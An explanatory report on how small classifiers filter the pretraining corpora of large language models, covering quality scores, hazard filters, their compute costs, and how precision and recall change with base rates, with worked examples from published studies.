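# Weak classifiers as gatekeepers of what stronger models learn

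## How small classifiers came to choose the training text of large models

A large language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first stage of its training, when it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous collection of text called the pretraining corpus. This text comes mostly from the web. Before training begins, developers discard most of the web text they gather. For the last part of this filtering they use gatekeeper classifiers, small models that give each document a score that determines whether it enters the corpus.

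A gatekeeper classifier is usually much weaker than the model whose text it selects. It may respond to vocabulary and style where the larger model could follow the argument, but the developer has to choose the text before the larger model exists. As a result, the larger model will lack some knowledge because the classifier scored a document badly, and will have other knowledge because the classifier failed to recognise what a document contained.

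### From a web crawl to a corpus

The usual starting point is Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that has crawled the web since 2007 and publishes a new crawl every month or two. The April 2024 release held 2.7 billion pages, or 386 tebibytes of HTML, according to the technical account of *FineWeb*. FineWeb is a corpus of 15 trillion tokens that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, built from 96 Common Crawl releases.

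Raw pages make poor training material. Much of the HTML is menus and boilerplate, the same page turns up on mirror sites and in successive crawls, and a good deal of what remains is advertising or lists of keywords. Developers usually deal with this in five stages:

1. Text extraction strips out the markup and page furniture and leaves the running text.
2. Language identification, often itself the work of a small classifier, discards pages in languages that the developer does not want.
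3. Rule-based filters drop pages with suspicious statistics, such as very few words or many repeated lines.
4. Deduplication removes copies and near-copies of the same document.
5. A classifier scores the documents that are left, and the developer keeps those on the right side of a cut-off.

*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) reports what share of documents remained after each filtering stage. The initial pool held 200 billion documents (240 trillion tokens) and covered all of Common Crawl before 2023. Language identification and rule-based filters left 19.9% of the documents, and the English requirement removed more than half of the pool. Deduplication reduced the share to 13.7%, and the classifier reduced it to 1.4%. The classifier rejected about nine in ten of the documents that reached it, or roughly 25 billion.

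The earlier stages affect which text reaches the classifier, sometimes unintentionally. Hugging Face at first deduplicated all its crawls together, newest first, which removed more than 90% of the text from the oldest ones. For one crawl from 2013, a model trained on the tenth that remained did worse than a model trained on the nine-tenths that had been removed. The remaining pages had no copy in any later crawl, and many were advertisements and badly formatted keyword lists. Deduplication had selected for bad text even though it didn't measure quality, so the company switched to deduplicating each crawl separately.

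### Quality filters and hazard filters

Gatekeeper classifiers do two jobs. One is quality filtering, which keeps the documents that the classifier scores as most useful or best written. The developer decides what counts as useful when training the classifier. Hugging Face's FineWeb-Edu selects for educational value, while DataComp-LM selects for resemblance to clear explanatory answers. The motive is mainly economic, since training on a token of spam costs as much as training on a token of a textbook. When Li and colleagues added DataComp-LM's quality classifier to a pipeline of rules and deduplication, the average score of a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 22 tasks rose from 27.5 to 30.2, where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The models trained with and without the classifier saw the same number of tokens.

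A hazard filter removes documents that it scores as dangerous or otherwise unwanted, such as sexual material involving minors or technical knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out text on biology related to biological weapons. They were concerned about open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. A few hundred steps of further training can often undo the safeguards that developers add after pretraining, and the researchers expected that knowledge a model had never acquired would be harder to bring out.

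If a quality filter keeps only the top-scoring tenth of documents, it will probably discard an unremarkable one. A hazard filter will probably let the same document through, because nothing in it produces a high score.

### The kinds of classifier

The classifiers in common use that need the least computation are word-count models, and the best known is fastText. It assigns a list of numbers to each word and each short sequence of words, averages these over the document, and applies a single linear formula to the average. The average keeps almost no information about how sentences fit together. fastText runs on ordinary processors and classifies text very quickly.

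The next larger classifiers are encoders about the size of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They have about 100 to 400 million parameters and process words in context, so they can treat the same term differently in a news report and in a laboratory protocol. O'Brien and colleagues used ModernBERT-Large, which has about 395 million parameters.

A developer can also ask a large language model whether a document is harmful or worth keeping, but this is expensive. In a 2025 post on its Alignment Science blog, Anthropic compared a classifier built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of its leading models, with a much smaller model fine-tuned for the task. The large model had an F1 score of 0.96 and the small one 0.94. F1 falls when a classifier misses targets or flags the wrong documents. The researchers used the small model because Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run over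 the whole corpus.

Many developers compromise by having a large model label a sample and training a small classifier to imitate those labels. O'Brien and colleagues had the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.3 judge about 75,000 web documents. They added scientific papers that experts had sorted to these. They also included versions of those papers rewritten as lectures, exams and articles, because a classifier trained only on journal papers may not recognise the same knowledge in other formats.

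Developers do not always settle for a small classifier reluctantly, since it can outperform a larger model. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, fastText scored 30.2, while a method that prompts a language model to rate each document scored 28.6. A linear classifier working on the output of a pretrained text encoder scored 27.2, slightly worse than no classifier at all. These results concern quality filtering, which has no agreed definition of the right answer, and they do not show that a word-count model would do as well at recognising hazardous virology.

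### What filtering costs

The arithmetic is simple. To run a neural network over one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training also requires a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter and costs about twice as much again. So for *D* tokens:

- scanning the text with a classifier of *C* parameters costs about 2*CD* operations;
- training a model of *P* parameters on it costs about 6*PD* operations;
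- the ratio of the first to the second is 2*CD* / 6*PD* = *C* / (3*P*).

(In a model that activates only some of its parameters for each token, *P* is the number it activates. fastText costs much less than the formula implies, since each word involves only its own small part of the model.)

Scanning every training token with a 400-million-parameter encoder adds about 1.9% to the compute needed to train a 6.9-billion-parameter language model (0.4 / (3 × 6.9)). Using Llama 3.3 70B as the classifier instead would take 3.4 times as much compute as training the model (70 / (3 × 6.9)).

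O'Brien and colleagues trained models of almost exactly this size and found that filtering took 2.62 × 10²⁰ operations, or 0.83% of training compute. Large models used about 1.78 × 10²⁰ of those operations to label documents and write the additional training examples. Running the ModernBERT classifier took only about 7.7 × 10¹⁹, or a quarter of one percent of training compute, because it never processed most of the corpus. Documents were first checked against a list of 6,178 technical terms, and only those containing at least two of the terms went to the classifier. The rest, about 92% of the pretraining documents, stayed in the corpus without further checks.

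The formula assumes that the classifier scans only the text on which the model later trains. A quality filter that keeps one token in ten has to scan ten times as much, so the ratio becomes 10*C* / (3*P*). For the 400-million-parameter encoder, that is 19% of the training compute instead of 1.9%, which helps explain why word-count models have lasted so long at this stage. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) makes the stronger claim that the size of pretraining corpora forces developers to rely on keyword lists, simple rules and lightweight classifiers, all of them imperfect.

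Compute limits don't force developers of the largest models to use such small classifiers, because the ratio of classifier compute to training compute shrinks as *P* grows. For a model with 690 billion active parameters, the same encoder would take about 0.02% of the training compute. A developer willing to use 1% could run a classifier of some 20 billion parameters, fifty times larger than the encoder.

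A classifier need not grow when the model does, and a filter built for one model can serve for later ones. In the model card for gpt-oss, its open-weight models of August 2025, OpenAI stated that it had removed hazardous biosecurity text by reusing the filters it built for GPT-4o, a model released in May 2024. Those filters cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) material. A companion paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), adds that OpenAI also cut several biology-related datasets by about half. Reusing a filter saves money because the labels are the expensive part and the developer has already paid for them. But any hazardous text that the old filter misses also reaches the new model, which may be able to learn more from it.

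### How to describe a filter's mistakes

A filter can wrongly remove a document or wrongly keep one. The more familiar terms, false positive and false negative, swap meanings between hazard filters and quality filters. A false positive is a harmless document that a hazard filter removes, or a poor document that a quality filter keeps.

Suppose that a hazard filter for dangerous biology processes 1,000 documents, with these invented results:

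| Kind of document | Total | Removed | Kept | Retention rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | 20 | 16 | 4 | 20% |
| Harmless biology | 60 | 20 | 40 | 67% |
| Everything else | 920 | 4 | 916 | 99.6% |
| All documents | 1,000 | 40 | 960 | 96% |

The **base rate** is the share of the corpus that belongs to the class the filter is meant to detect, here 20 in 1,000, or 2%. **Recall** is the share of documents that should be removed that the filter did remove, here 16 of 20, or 80%. **Precision** is the share of removed documents that should have been removed, here 16 of 40, or 40%. The other 60% of the documents this filter removed were harmless, even though it kept 956 of the 980 harmless documents.

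The **retention rate** is the share of a given kind of document that the filter keeps, and it shows losses that precision and recall do not. The filter kept 96% of the corpus but removed a third of the harmless biology. A model trained on the filtered corpus would still get nearly all the cookery and sports reporting, but much less ordinary biology.

The **threshold** is the score at which the filter switches from keeping documents to removing them. Lowering a hazard filter's threshold makes the filter remove more documents, so recall rises or stays the same and precision usually falls. The choice of threshold can matter as much as the classifier. O'Brien and colleagues tried ModernBERT at two thresholds on a scale from 0 to 1. In the last phase of training, which used a smaller and more specialised set of documents, they removed 4.96% of the documents with the threshold at 0.0105 and 2.02%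 with it at 0.5. Developers of quality filters often set the threshold by rank instead, keeping the top tenth of documents whatever their scores.

### What developers disclose

OpenAI and Anthropic both state in general terms that they filter their training data. In the system card for GPT-5 (2025), OpenAI said it filtered data for quality and used safety classifiers and its Moderation API, which flags harmful text, to keep out harmful or sensitive content. In the card for GPT-5.6 (2026), OpenAI again mentioned rigorous filtering for quality and a set of safety classifiers.

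The passage on training data in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is shorter and mentions only a "data processing pipeline" that, among other things, reduces personal information. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI attributes part of the model's improved alignment to the composition of its pretraining data. This suggests that the company now selects text to shape the model's behaviour as well as its knowledge, though it does not explain how it makes the selection.

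OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which the European Union's AI Act requires, states that the model trained on more than 10 trillion tokens of text, including text from Common Crawl. Public datasets went through quality filtering, deduplication and safety filtering, according to the summary, and the company's measures to exclude illegal material "may include" keyword rules and model-based classifiers.

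Anthropic describes its filtering about as briefly. Its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) lists "deduplication and classification" among its data cleaning and filtering methods. Its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5, also names Common Crawl, gives a total of more than 10 trillion tokens, and describes the removal of illegal content through "active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking". Shilov and colleagues cite documents from Meta and the report on Google's Gemma 3 models as evidence that pretraining filters are spreading among leading developers.

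In their 2026 statements on training data, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic reports how large its classifiers are, what share of text the classifiers remove or how often they are wrong. Almost all such figures come from researchers who publish their corpora and filters, and from experiments on models much smaller than the ones these companies sell.

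## What a quality score measures

The best-known published quality filters use a small classifier trained in one of two ways. Some classifiers are trained to distinguish a reference set of good text from ordinary web pages, and others to predict the grades that a large language model would give. Developers usually call the output of either kind a quality score, but the first measures how much a text resembles the reference set rather than ordinary web pages, while the second estimates the language model's grade.

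### Telling a reference set from the web

For GPT-3, OpenAI used an early version of the first recipe. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes training a logistic regression, a linear formula whose output is converted to a probability, on each document's word counts. The positive examples came from WebText (pages that Reddit users had linked to), Wikipedia and a collection of books, and the negative examples from unfiltered Common Crawl. The score estimates how likely a document is to have come from the curated collections.

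GPT-3's filter selected documents partly at random instead of using a fixed threshold. For each document, the program drew a random number from a Pareto distribution, in which large values are rare, and kept the document if the number exceeded 1 minus the score. In the version of the distribution that OpenAI used, a document with score *s* survives with probability 1 / (2 − *s*)^α, where α sets the strictness. At α = 8, a document that scores 0.9 has a 47% chance of surviving, and one that scores 0 has a 1 in 256 chance. The corpus therefore keeps a little low-scoring text. The filter still discarded most of what it scored, about 98.7% according to Gao (2021) in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*.

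Li and colleagues used a simpler version for DataComp-LM. They trained a fastText classifier to distinguish reference data from a random sample of web text that had already passed rule-based filters, then kept the top-scoring tenth of documents. The reference data came from two sources. OpenHermes 2.5 is a collection of instructions and answers, largely generated by language models, for training AI assistants. ELI5 comes from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", where people answer questions in simple terms. Li and colleagues also tried Wikipedia, books and an open imitation of WebText as reference data, and chose among the candidates by training models and comparing benchmark scores.

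*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (Mizrahi, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) measured this classifier's effect on a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Average accuracy on ten benchmarks rose from 63.3% to 64.8%, but the gain was very uneven. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, rose from 54.6% to 63.1%, while four of the ten scores fell slightly.

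### Imitating a larger model's grades

The second recipe produced FineWeb-Edu. The Hugging Face team had Llama-3-70B-Instruct grade 460,000 web pages for educational value from 0 to 5 (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024, *The FineWeb Datasets*). Each grade was the sum of points for separate criteria. To stop the model from favouring highly technical pages, such as research paper abstracts, the team told it to focus on grade-school and middle-school knowledge. A page could therefore get a lower grade for being too advanced.

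The team then trained a small model to predict the grades by fitting a linear formula to the output of an existing encoder, which turns a text into a list of numbers. They used 410,000 of the graded pages and left the encoder itself unchanged. The encoder has 110 million parameters and reads at most 512 tokens, or a few hundred words (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026, *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*), so the score of a long article normally reflects only its opening.

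The classifier rounds its prediction to a whole number, and the usual threshold is 3. It reached an F1 score of 82% on the 50,000 graded pages held out for testing, with Llama's grades taken as correct. Scoring all of FineWeb took 6,000 H100 GPU hours. The filter removed 92% of the dataset and left 1.3 trillion tokens.

Penedo and colleagues compared two 1.7-billion-parameter models, each trained on 350 billion tokens, one from FineWeb and the other from FineWeb-Edu. The educational filter raised accuracy on MMLU from 33% to 37% and on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46% to 57%. It also increased the share of the corpus about education, history and politics, and reduced the share about business, law, entertainment and travel. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu predicted Wikipedia, academic papers and computer code better than the FineWeb model did, but predicted general web pages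 and Reddit posts less well.

Developers are now extending this kind of filtering to other languages. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) describes FineWeb2-HQ, which has a separate DataComp-LM-style classifier for each of 20 languages, and MuRating, which combines the scores of English classifiers and uses machine translation to cover 17 languages.

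### What an ideal classifier would select

Mathematically, the first recipe does not select the web pages most like the reference set, even if its classifier makes no mistakes.

Let *p*_HQ(*x*) be the probability of drawing document *x* from the reference set, and *p*_LQ(*x*) the probability of drawing it from the web. (The labels stand for "high quality" and "low quality".) Suppose that the developer trains the classifier on equal numbers of documents from each, and that its output is exactly the probability that a document came from the reference set. Bayes' rule then gives the score:

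*s*(*x*) = *p*_HQ(*x*) / (*p*_HQ(*x*) + *p*_LQ(*x*))

Dividing the top and bottom by *p*_LQ(*x*), and writing *r*(*x*) for the ratio *p*_HQ(*x*) / *p*_LQ(*x*), turns this into:

*s*(*x*) = *r*(*x*) / (1 + *r*(*x*))

The score rises whenever *r* rises, so ranking documents by score is the same as ranking them by *r*. Unequal numbers of training examples would change the scores but not the order. A document can reach a high ratio by being common in the reference set or by being rare on the web. Halving its frequency on the web raises its rank as much as doubling its frequency in the reference set.

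Here is an example with invented frequencies, for two kinds of document:

| Kind of document | Per 100,000 in the reference set | Per 100,000 on the web | Ratio *r* | Score *s* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-interest explainer | 400 | 800 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Worked answer to a physics question | 100 | 5 | 20 | 0.95 |

The explainer is four times as typical of the reference set, but the physics answer scores much higher because the web has so few documents like it. If the developer keeps only documents that score above 0.5, the corpus will contain no explainers, even though they make up 0.4% of the reference set.

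A developer who wanted a corpus resembling the reference set would use importance sampling, which draws web documents at random, weighted so that each kind appears as often as it does in the reference set. Explainers would then be four times as common as physics answers.

### Better benchmarks, worse prediction

The derivation assumes an ideal classifier, which nobody has. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2026) tested whether real filters behave the same way. The paper first appeared in 2025, and a revised version was in the 2026 programme of ICML, a machine-learning conference.

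The researchers started with RedPajama-V2, a web corpus of 32 trillion tokens, and built filters from several reference sets. These included OpenOrca (3 million instructions and answers), KnowledgePile (1 million documents), the DataComp-LM mixture of OpenHermes and ELI5, openwebmath (6.3 million pages of mathematics), and about 2,000 questions from ARC-Easy. For each reference set, they varied *k*, the fraction of the corpus that the filter keeps, and trained models of 350 million parameters on the results. Even the smallest *k* left enough text to train without repetition, so the differences between the models came from the choice of text.

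Models trained on the filtered text were tested for accuracy on ARC-Easy and for loss on the reference set, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. For every reference set except openwebmath, accuracy generally rose as the filter became stricter. For every reference set except ARC-Easy, the loss fell as the filter began to remove text, then rose as it became stricter. With OpenOrca and KnowledgePile, the strictest filters produced models that predicted the reference set worse than a model trained on the unfiltered corpus. If the filter worked by finding text like the reference set, the loss should have kept falling as accuracy rose.

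According to Nait Saada and colleagues, this happens because the filter in effect filters the reference set too. As *k* shrinks, a document needs a higher ratio *r* to enter the corpus. Any kind of reference document that is also common on the web, like the explainers in the example, then falls below the threshold. The model trains on nothing similar and predicts such documents badly. A perfectly trained model's loss on the reference set equals the set's entropy, which is fixed, plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the filtered corpus departs from the set. A rising loss therefore suggests that the corpus is moving away from the reference set, though a model with 350 million parameters is some way from perfect.

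The researchers checked the explanation by sorting KnowledgePile by the classifier's scores and dividing it into ten equal parts. Stricter filtering steadily lowered the loss on the top-scoring tenth and sharply raised it on the bottom tenth. The average loss over all ten parts gives the U-curve.

They argue that benchmark accuracy improves because the reference documents most like ordinary web text are probably the poorer ones, so losing them does little harm. Further training on the top tenth of KnowledgePile improved a 1.3-billion-parameter model's ARC-Easy accuracy, while training on the same number of tokens from the whole of KnowledgePile did not.

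A comparison with importance sampling supports the same conclusion. With OpenOrca as the reference set, importance sampling produced models that predicted OpenOrca better than models trained on the classifier's selection but scored lower on the benchmark. With ARC-Easy as the reference set, importance sampling did better on both measures. Imitating a reference set closely seems to help when the reference set is the test itself.

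They also report that filtered text can be better for training than the reference set, but their evidence for this is less convincing. They used OpenOrca to select the top 20% of the web corpus and treated that selection as a new, very large reference set. They then trained a second classifier to recognise this set and used it to select the top 1% of the web corpus. A model trained on the 1% reached 53.8% accuracy, against 50.1% for a model trained on the 20%. This shows that a second, stricter round of filtering helped. But because the new reference set was itself filtered web text, the result provides little evidence about how filtered web pages would compare with an equally large body of hand-picked text.

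### A test that does not use benchmarks

If the score measured quality in general, one might expect high-scoring text to be better training material whatever the model had to predict afterwards. To test this, Nait Saada and colleagues define dataset A as better *data-conditioned* than dataset B if a model trained on A predicts B at least as well as a model trained on B itself.

With perfect training and plenty of data, no dataset could prepare a model for B better than B itself. But real training is imperfect, and messy text can slow it down enough that cleaner text prepares the model better.

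The researchers first tried the test on text whose quality they controlled by shuffling the tokens in some of the RedPajama documents. This produced datasets that ranged from wholly intact to badly scrambled. The datasets mostly passed the test, because a model trained on a less scrambled dataset usually predicted a more scrambled one better than a model trained on the more scrambled one did. Models trained on wholly intact text were an exception.

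When a classifier built on OpenOrca scored the text, training on higher-scoring text did not generally improve the prediction of lower-scoring text. When the researchers divided the web corpus into separate bands by score, the bands did not form a single order from worst to best. A middling band ranked above the bottom 30%, as expected, but also above the top 5%. A model trained on the middling documents predicted the top-scoring documents at least as well as a model trained on those top-scoring documents. This may be because the middling band was more diverse.

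This test is demanding because text that helps a model pass science exams may not help it predict advertisements or forum chatter, and a developer may not care whether it does. The failure is evidence against treating the score as a scale from dirty to clean text, but it doesn't show that high-scoring text is bad training material.

The failure may be partly due to classifiers picking up accidental features of the reference set. Documents in OpenOrca are shorter than those in RedPajama, and the classifier learned to give short documents high scores. Selecting OpenOrca documents by length did not remove this bias, which disappeared only when the researchers also matched the lengths of the web documents used as negative examples.

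### How much to keep

Even a useful score does not determine how strictly a developer should filter. In 2021, Gao tested different settings of a GPT-3-style filter, using an open imitation of WebText as the reference set. The mildest setting discarded 41% of documents and the strictest 93%. For each setting, Gao collected 40 gigabytes of filtered text and trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on it, so stricter filtering did not reduce the amount of training data. As filtering became stricter, average accuracy on 13 tasks rose at first and then fell.

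Gao attributed the fall to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop working once people optimise for it. Mild filtering removes spam, which correctly gets low scores, but strict filtering has to choose among documents that are all fairly good. Among those, the score mainly reflects how closely a document resembles pages that Reddit users link to. Gao tested this with a second classifier that recognised text resembling books. The share of book-like text stayed level until the filter was discarding about 60% of documents and then dropped sharply, whereas it should have grown if the filter had been selecting good writing in general. Text resembling medical abstracts began to disappear even earlier.

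How strict a filter can be before it lowers accuracy therefore depends on the reference set and the test. In the experiments by Nait Saada and colleagues, ARC-Easy accuracy dipped at the smallest values of *k* only when the reference set was openwebmath, probably because the filter was then selecting pages too specialised to help with general school science.

The second recipe has the same problem. Hugging Face found that thresholds above 3 improved results on tests of knowledge and reasoning but clearly worsened them on HellaSwag and PIQA, which test common sense about everyday situations and physical objects. It chose 3 as a compromise between benchmarks. It also released a version with a threshold of 2, which keeps 5.4 trillion tokens, about four times as many as the version with a threshold of 3.

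Larger models may need less filtering. Mizrahi and colleagues ranked an already cleaned corpus, Nemotron-CC, by its similarity to benchmark questions and trained models on the top 3%, 10%, 30% or all of it. The top 3% was best for training runs of about 10²⁰ operations, and the top 10% for runs of about 10²². For 10²³ operations they predict that 30% is best. They summarise the trend with a formula in which *C* is the number of training operations:

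best percentage to keep ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁵ × *C*^0.25

By this formula, the best percentage of the corpus to keep doubles each time training compute grows sixteenfold. If the formula held, it would reach 100% at about 4 × 10²⁵ operations. That is far beyond the evidence, since the runs behind the scaling curves used at most about 6 × 10²¹ operations, and Mizrahi and colleagues warn that another type of curve might fit better at the extreme. The trend was also much weaker when they trained a model of fixed size on more and more text, as developers often do. Nait Saada and colleagues looked for a similar trend with ordinary reference sets and found nothing clear once they allowed for noise. They suspect the disagreement comes from the extrapolation.

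In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) conclude that, with enough compute, it is best not to filter at all. They drew a random sample of 670 million tokens from the raw crawl behind DataComp-LM and made five filtered versions. The mildest filter kept about half of the tokens, and the full DataComp-LM pipeline kept 2.1%. They then trained models of various sizes on each version, often with many passes over the same text. Most of the filters helped the smallest models. For models with 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered sample eventually gave a lower loss than all five filtered versions, including when the test text came from FineWeb-Edu.

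For the whole crawl, Mohri and colleagues project that unfiltered text would overtake rule-based filtering once training compute reaches around 10³⁰ operations. They estimate that the largest current pretraining runs use about 5 × 10²⁶, or one two-thousandth of that, and they expect filtering to remain important wherever compute is the constraint. If both their projection and the trend found by Mizrahi and colleagues are roughly right, developers should loosen their filters gradually as compute grows but not expect to abandon them soon.

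A strict filter also leaves less text to train on. The top tenth of Nemotron-CC contains 630 billion tokens, while commercial models often train on more than 15 trillion. Developers can make up part of the difference by repeating text. In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) found that ten passes over DataComp-LM's filtered corpus could beat one pass over the ten-times-larger corpus it came from, if they adjusted a training setting that limits overfitting. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) reports a similar advantage for German, which has much less text available than English.

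### Useful for benchmarks, silent on truth

Both quality-scoring recipes raise benchmark accuracy for the same number of training tokens, so a developer with a fixed budget has good reason to use one.

Quality classifiers work at least partly because developers design them around benchmarks. Li and colleagues compared reference sets by benchmark results, and Hugging Face chose its threshold the same way. Mizrahi and colleagues targeted benchmarks explicitly. They gave high scores to documents close to any one of thousands of benchmark questions, then trained a fastText classifier to predict those scores. When this classifier filtered the same corpus that Li and colleagues had used, models trained on the result matched the accuracy of those trained with the DataComp-LM filter, using about 55% of the training compute.

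Which documents the method rated as good depended on the benchmarks it targeted. When it targeted only MMLU, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 53.0% on MMLU and 50.8% on HellaSwag. When it targeted only HellaSwag, the model scored 28.7% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and 61.5% on HellaSwag. Targeting all ten standard benchmarks together gave the best average on those ten, but the resulting model averaged 44.2% on 39 other benchmarks, behind the 46.3% of a model trained with the DataComp-LM filter.

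Successful filters also don't all seem to find the same "good" text. The DataComp-LM filter and a version of the method aimed at the 39 other benchmarks produced almost equally capable models, but their selections of the top tenth of documents agreed only 32% of the time.

Neither recipe checks whether a document is true. Replacing "Paris" with "Copenhagen" in a long article about the capital of France would hardly change fastText's score. The prompt behind FineWeb-Edu concerns educational value, and the small classifier that imitates the grades cannot look anything up. Presentation does affect scores. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz raised the scores of web pages by having a language model, told to preserve the information, rewrite them in the style of Wikipedia.

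A low score also doesn't mean that a model would learn nothing from a document. Mohri and colleagues added documents with shuffled words, which no sensible quality filter would keep, to the training text. With enough training, a model of 330 million parameters did better on most of these mixtures than without the shuffled documents, presumably because they still show which words occur together. Nait Saada and colleagues conclude in the lay summary of *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* that current filters may not measure quality "as directly as commonly assumed".

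FineWeb-Edu's small classifier has an F1 score of 82%, measured against Llama's ratings. A document counts as wrongly removed if Llama rated it at least 3 and the classifier rated it lower. If both models rated it below 3, its removal counts as correct, even if a larger model could have learned something from it that appears nowhere else in the corpus.

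## Error rates on a corpus of hundreds of millions of documents

Developers test a classifier on a few thousand labelled documents and then run it on hundreds of millions. A hazard filter that wrongly removes one harmless document in a hundred will remove about ten of 1,000 harmless test documents, and about four million documents from a corpus of 400 million. Precision on the full corpus is harder to estimate from a test set, because it depends on how common the target class is, and test sets usually contain far more of that class than the web does.

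### Why precision falls on the web

Let π be the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the wrongful-removal rate, which is the share of documents outside the target class that the filter removes. In a corpus of *N* documents, the filter correctly removes π*rN* and wrongly removes (1 − π)*fN*. Precision is the first number divided by the sum of the two, and *N* cancels out:

precision = π*r* / (π*r* + (1 − π)*f*)

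A filter with 95% recall that wrongly removes 1% of harmless documents has a precision of 99% on a test set where half the documents are hazardous. Its precision falls to 49% on a corpus where 1% are hazardous, and to 9% where 0.1% are. The filter's error rates are the same in each case, but as hazardous documents become rarer, harmless ones make up more of what it removes. As a rough guide, a filter for a rare class needs a wrongful-removal rate below the base rate if most of its removals are to be correct.

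F1 has the same weakness, because it combines precision with recall. The scores of 0.94 and 0.96 that Anthropic reported for its two classifiers would change on a test set with a different base rate.

Researchers who collect text in uncommon languages ran into this problem early. Their classifiers select documents to keep, so *f* is the share of text in other languages that they wrongly accept. *GlotLID* (2023), which presents a classifier for more than 1,600 languages, gives the example of a language that makes up 1% of the text. If the classifier wrongly accepts 1% of the rest, about half of the resulting corpus will be in the wrong language.

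*Language ID in the Wild* (Caswell, Breiner and colleagues, 2020) gives a more extreme example, a language with 10,000 pages on a web of 100 billion. A classifier with 99% recall finds 9,900 of those pages. If it also wrongly accepts 0.01% of the rest, it adds 10 million pages in other languages, and less than 0.1% of the collection is in the target language.

Their own classifiers had average F1 scores above 90% on test data. But when people checked the text that these classifiers had collected from the web, they found that for many of the less common languages, only around 5% of it was in the right language. Base rates were only part of the cause. Half of the text collected as Oromo, a language spoken mainly in Ethiopia, consisted of English sentences that contained the word "essay" at least three times, because the letter sequences in "essay" are common in Oromo. The classifier had been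 trained on clean text that did not include pages like these. The formula corrects for a change in the base rate, but it assumes that *r* and *f* stay the same, and both can change when the classifier is run on a different kind of text.

### A keyword list and its test set

O'Brien and colleagues published enough detail about their biology filter for readers to follow the calculation on a real corpus. They used 24,453 scientific papers from WMDP as a stand-in for truly dangerous text, which they did not try to collect. WMDP is a public set of data and exam questions that experts assembled to study hazardous knowledge in language models. The filter had to find documents with the same kind of content, called target documents here.

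The first stage of the filter flags any document that contains at least two terms from a keyword list. To build the list, O'Brien and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B extract scientific terms from 15,231 of the target papers and then judge each term again on its own. They compared how often each term appeared in target papers and in general biology papers, and dropped it if target papers accounted for less than 40% of its occurrences. A term could therefore stay on the list even if it appeared more often in general biology papers.

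In some training runs, the researchers used a second stage, a ModernBERT classifier trained on 198,184 documents, about a third of them targets. ModernBERT can process up to 8,192 tokens at a time, so they split longer documents into pieces and removed a document if any piece scored above the threshold. A book-length document therefore has many more chances to cross the threshold than a short one.

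They published precision and recall for the list but not for ModernBERT. The test set had 30,330 documents, of which 10,809, or 36%, were targets. The list's recall was 98.21% and its precision 44.02%, and these two figures give the wrongful-removal rate:

- The list correctly flagged 98.21% of 10,809 documents, or about 10,616.
- These were 44.02% of everything it flagged, so it flagged about 24,116 documents in all.
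- The other 13,500 were errors. The test set had 19,521 documents outside the target class, so the list wrongly flagged 69% of them.

The documents in this test were far from ordinary web pages, on which a 69% wrongful-removal rate would make the list useless. The list had already flagged all the web pages in the test, which Llama 3.3 70B then labelled. Llama judged 6,637 of them not to be targets, and each of these counts as an error by the list. Without the pages that Llama labelled, the list's precision rises to 58% and its wrongful-removal rate falls to 53%. The other non-target documents included general biology papers, rewritten versions of some of those papers, and texts on subjects such as computer security and law.

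Difficult examples like these help train a classifier to separate virology from the rest of biology, but they make precision on a test set a poor guide to the filter's precision on a corpus. Shilov and colleagues cite 44% as the filter's precision and link it to the removal of more than 8% of the training data. However, the 44% comes from a test set with a base rate of 36%, not from the corpus.

### What the list removed from 410 million documents

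The pretraining corpus had 409,935,485 documents. The list flagged 8.42% of them, or about 34.5 million, and in the strictest version of the filter the researchers removed them all. Nobody knows how many were targets, since O'Brien and colleagues did not measure the base rate. **Assume, for the sake of the calculation, that 1% of the corpus belonged to the target class, and that the list's recall was 98%, as on the test set.** Then:

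- The corpus contained about 4.1 million target documents.
- The list removed 98% of these, or about 4.02 million, and wrongly kept about 82,000.
- The other 30.5 million documents that it removed were not targets.
- Its precision on the corpus was 4.02 / 34.5, or about 12%.
- Its wrongful-removal rate was 30.5 million out of 405.8 million, or 7.5%.

On the corpus, the wrongful-removal rate is about a ninth of its value on the test set because most web pages are nothing like a biology paper. Even so, precision is much lower than on the test set because 99% of the documents in the corpus are outside the target class.

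The result depends heavily on the assumed base rate. The table below keeps the recall at 98% and the flagged share at 8.42%:

| Assumed base rate | Target documents | Wrongly kept | Wrongly removed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.41 million | 8,000 | 34.1 million | 1.2% |
| 1% | 4.1 million | 82,000 | 30.5 million | 12% |
| 3% | 12.3 million | 246,000 | 22.5 million | 35% |

For the precision on the corpus to be 44%, about 3.8% of all the documents would have to be targets.

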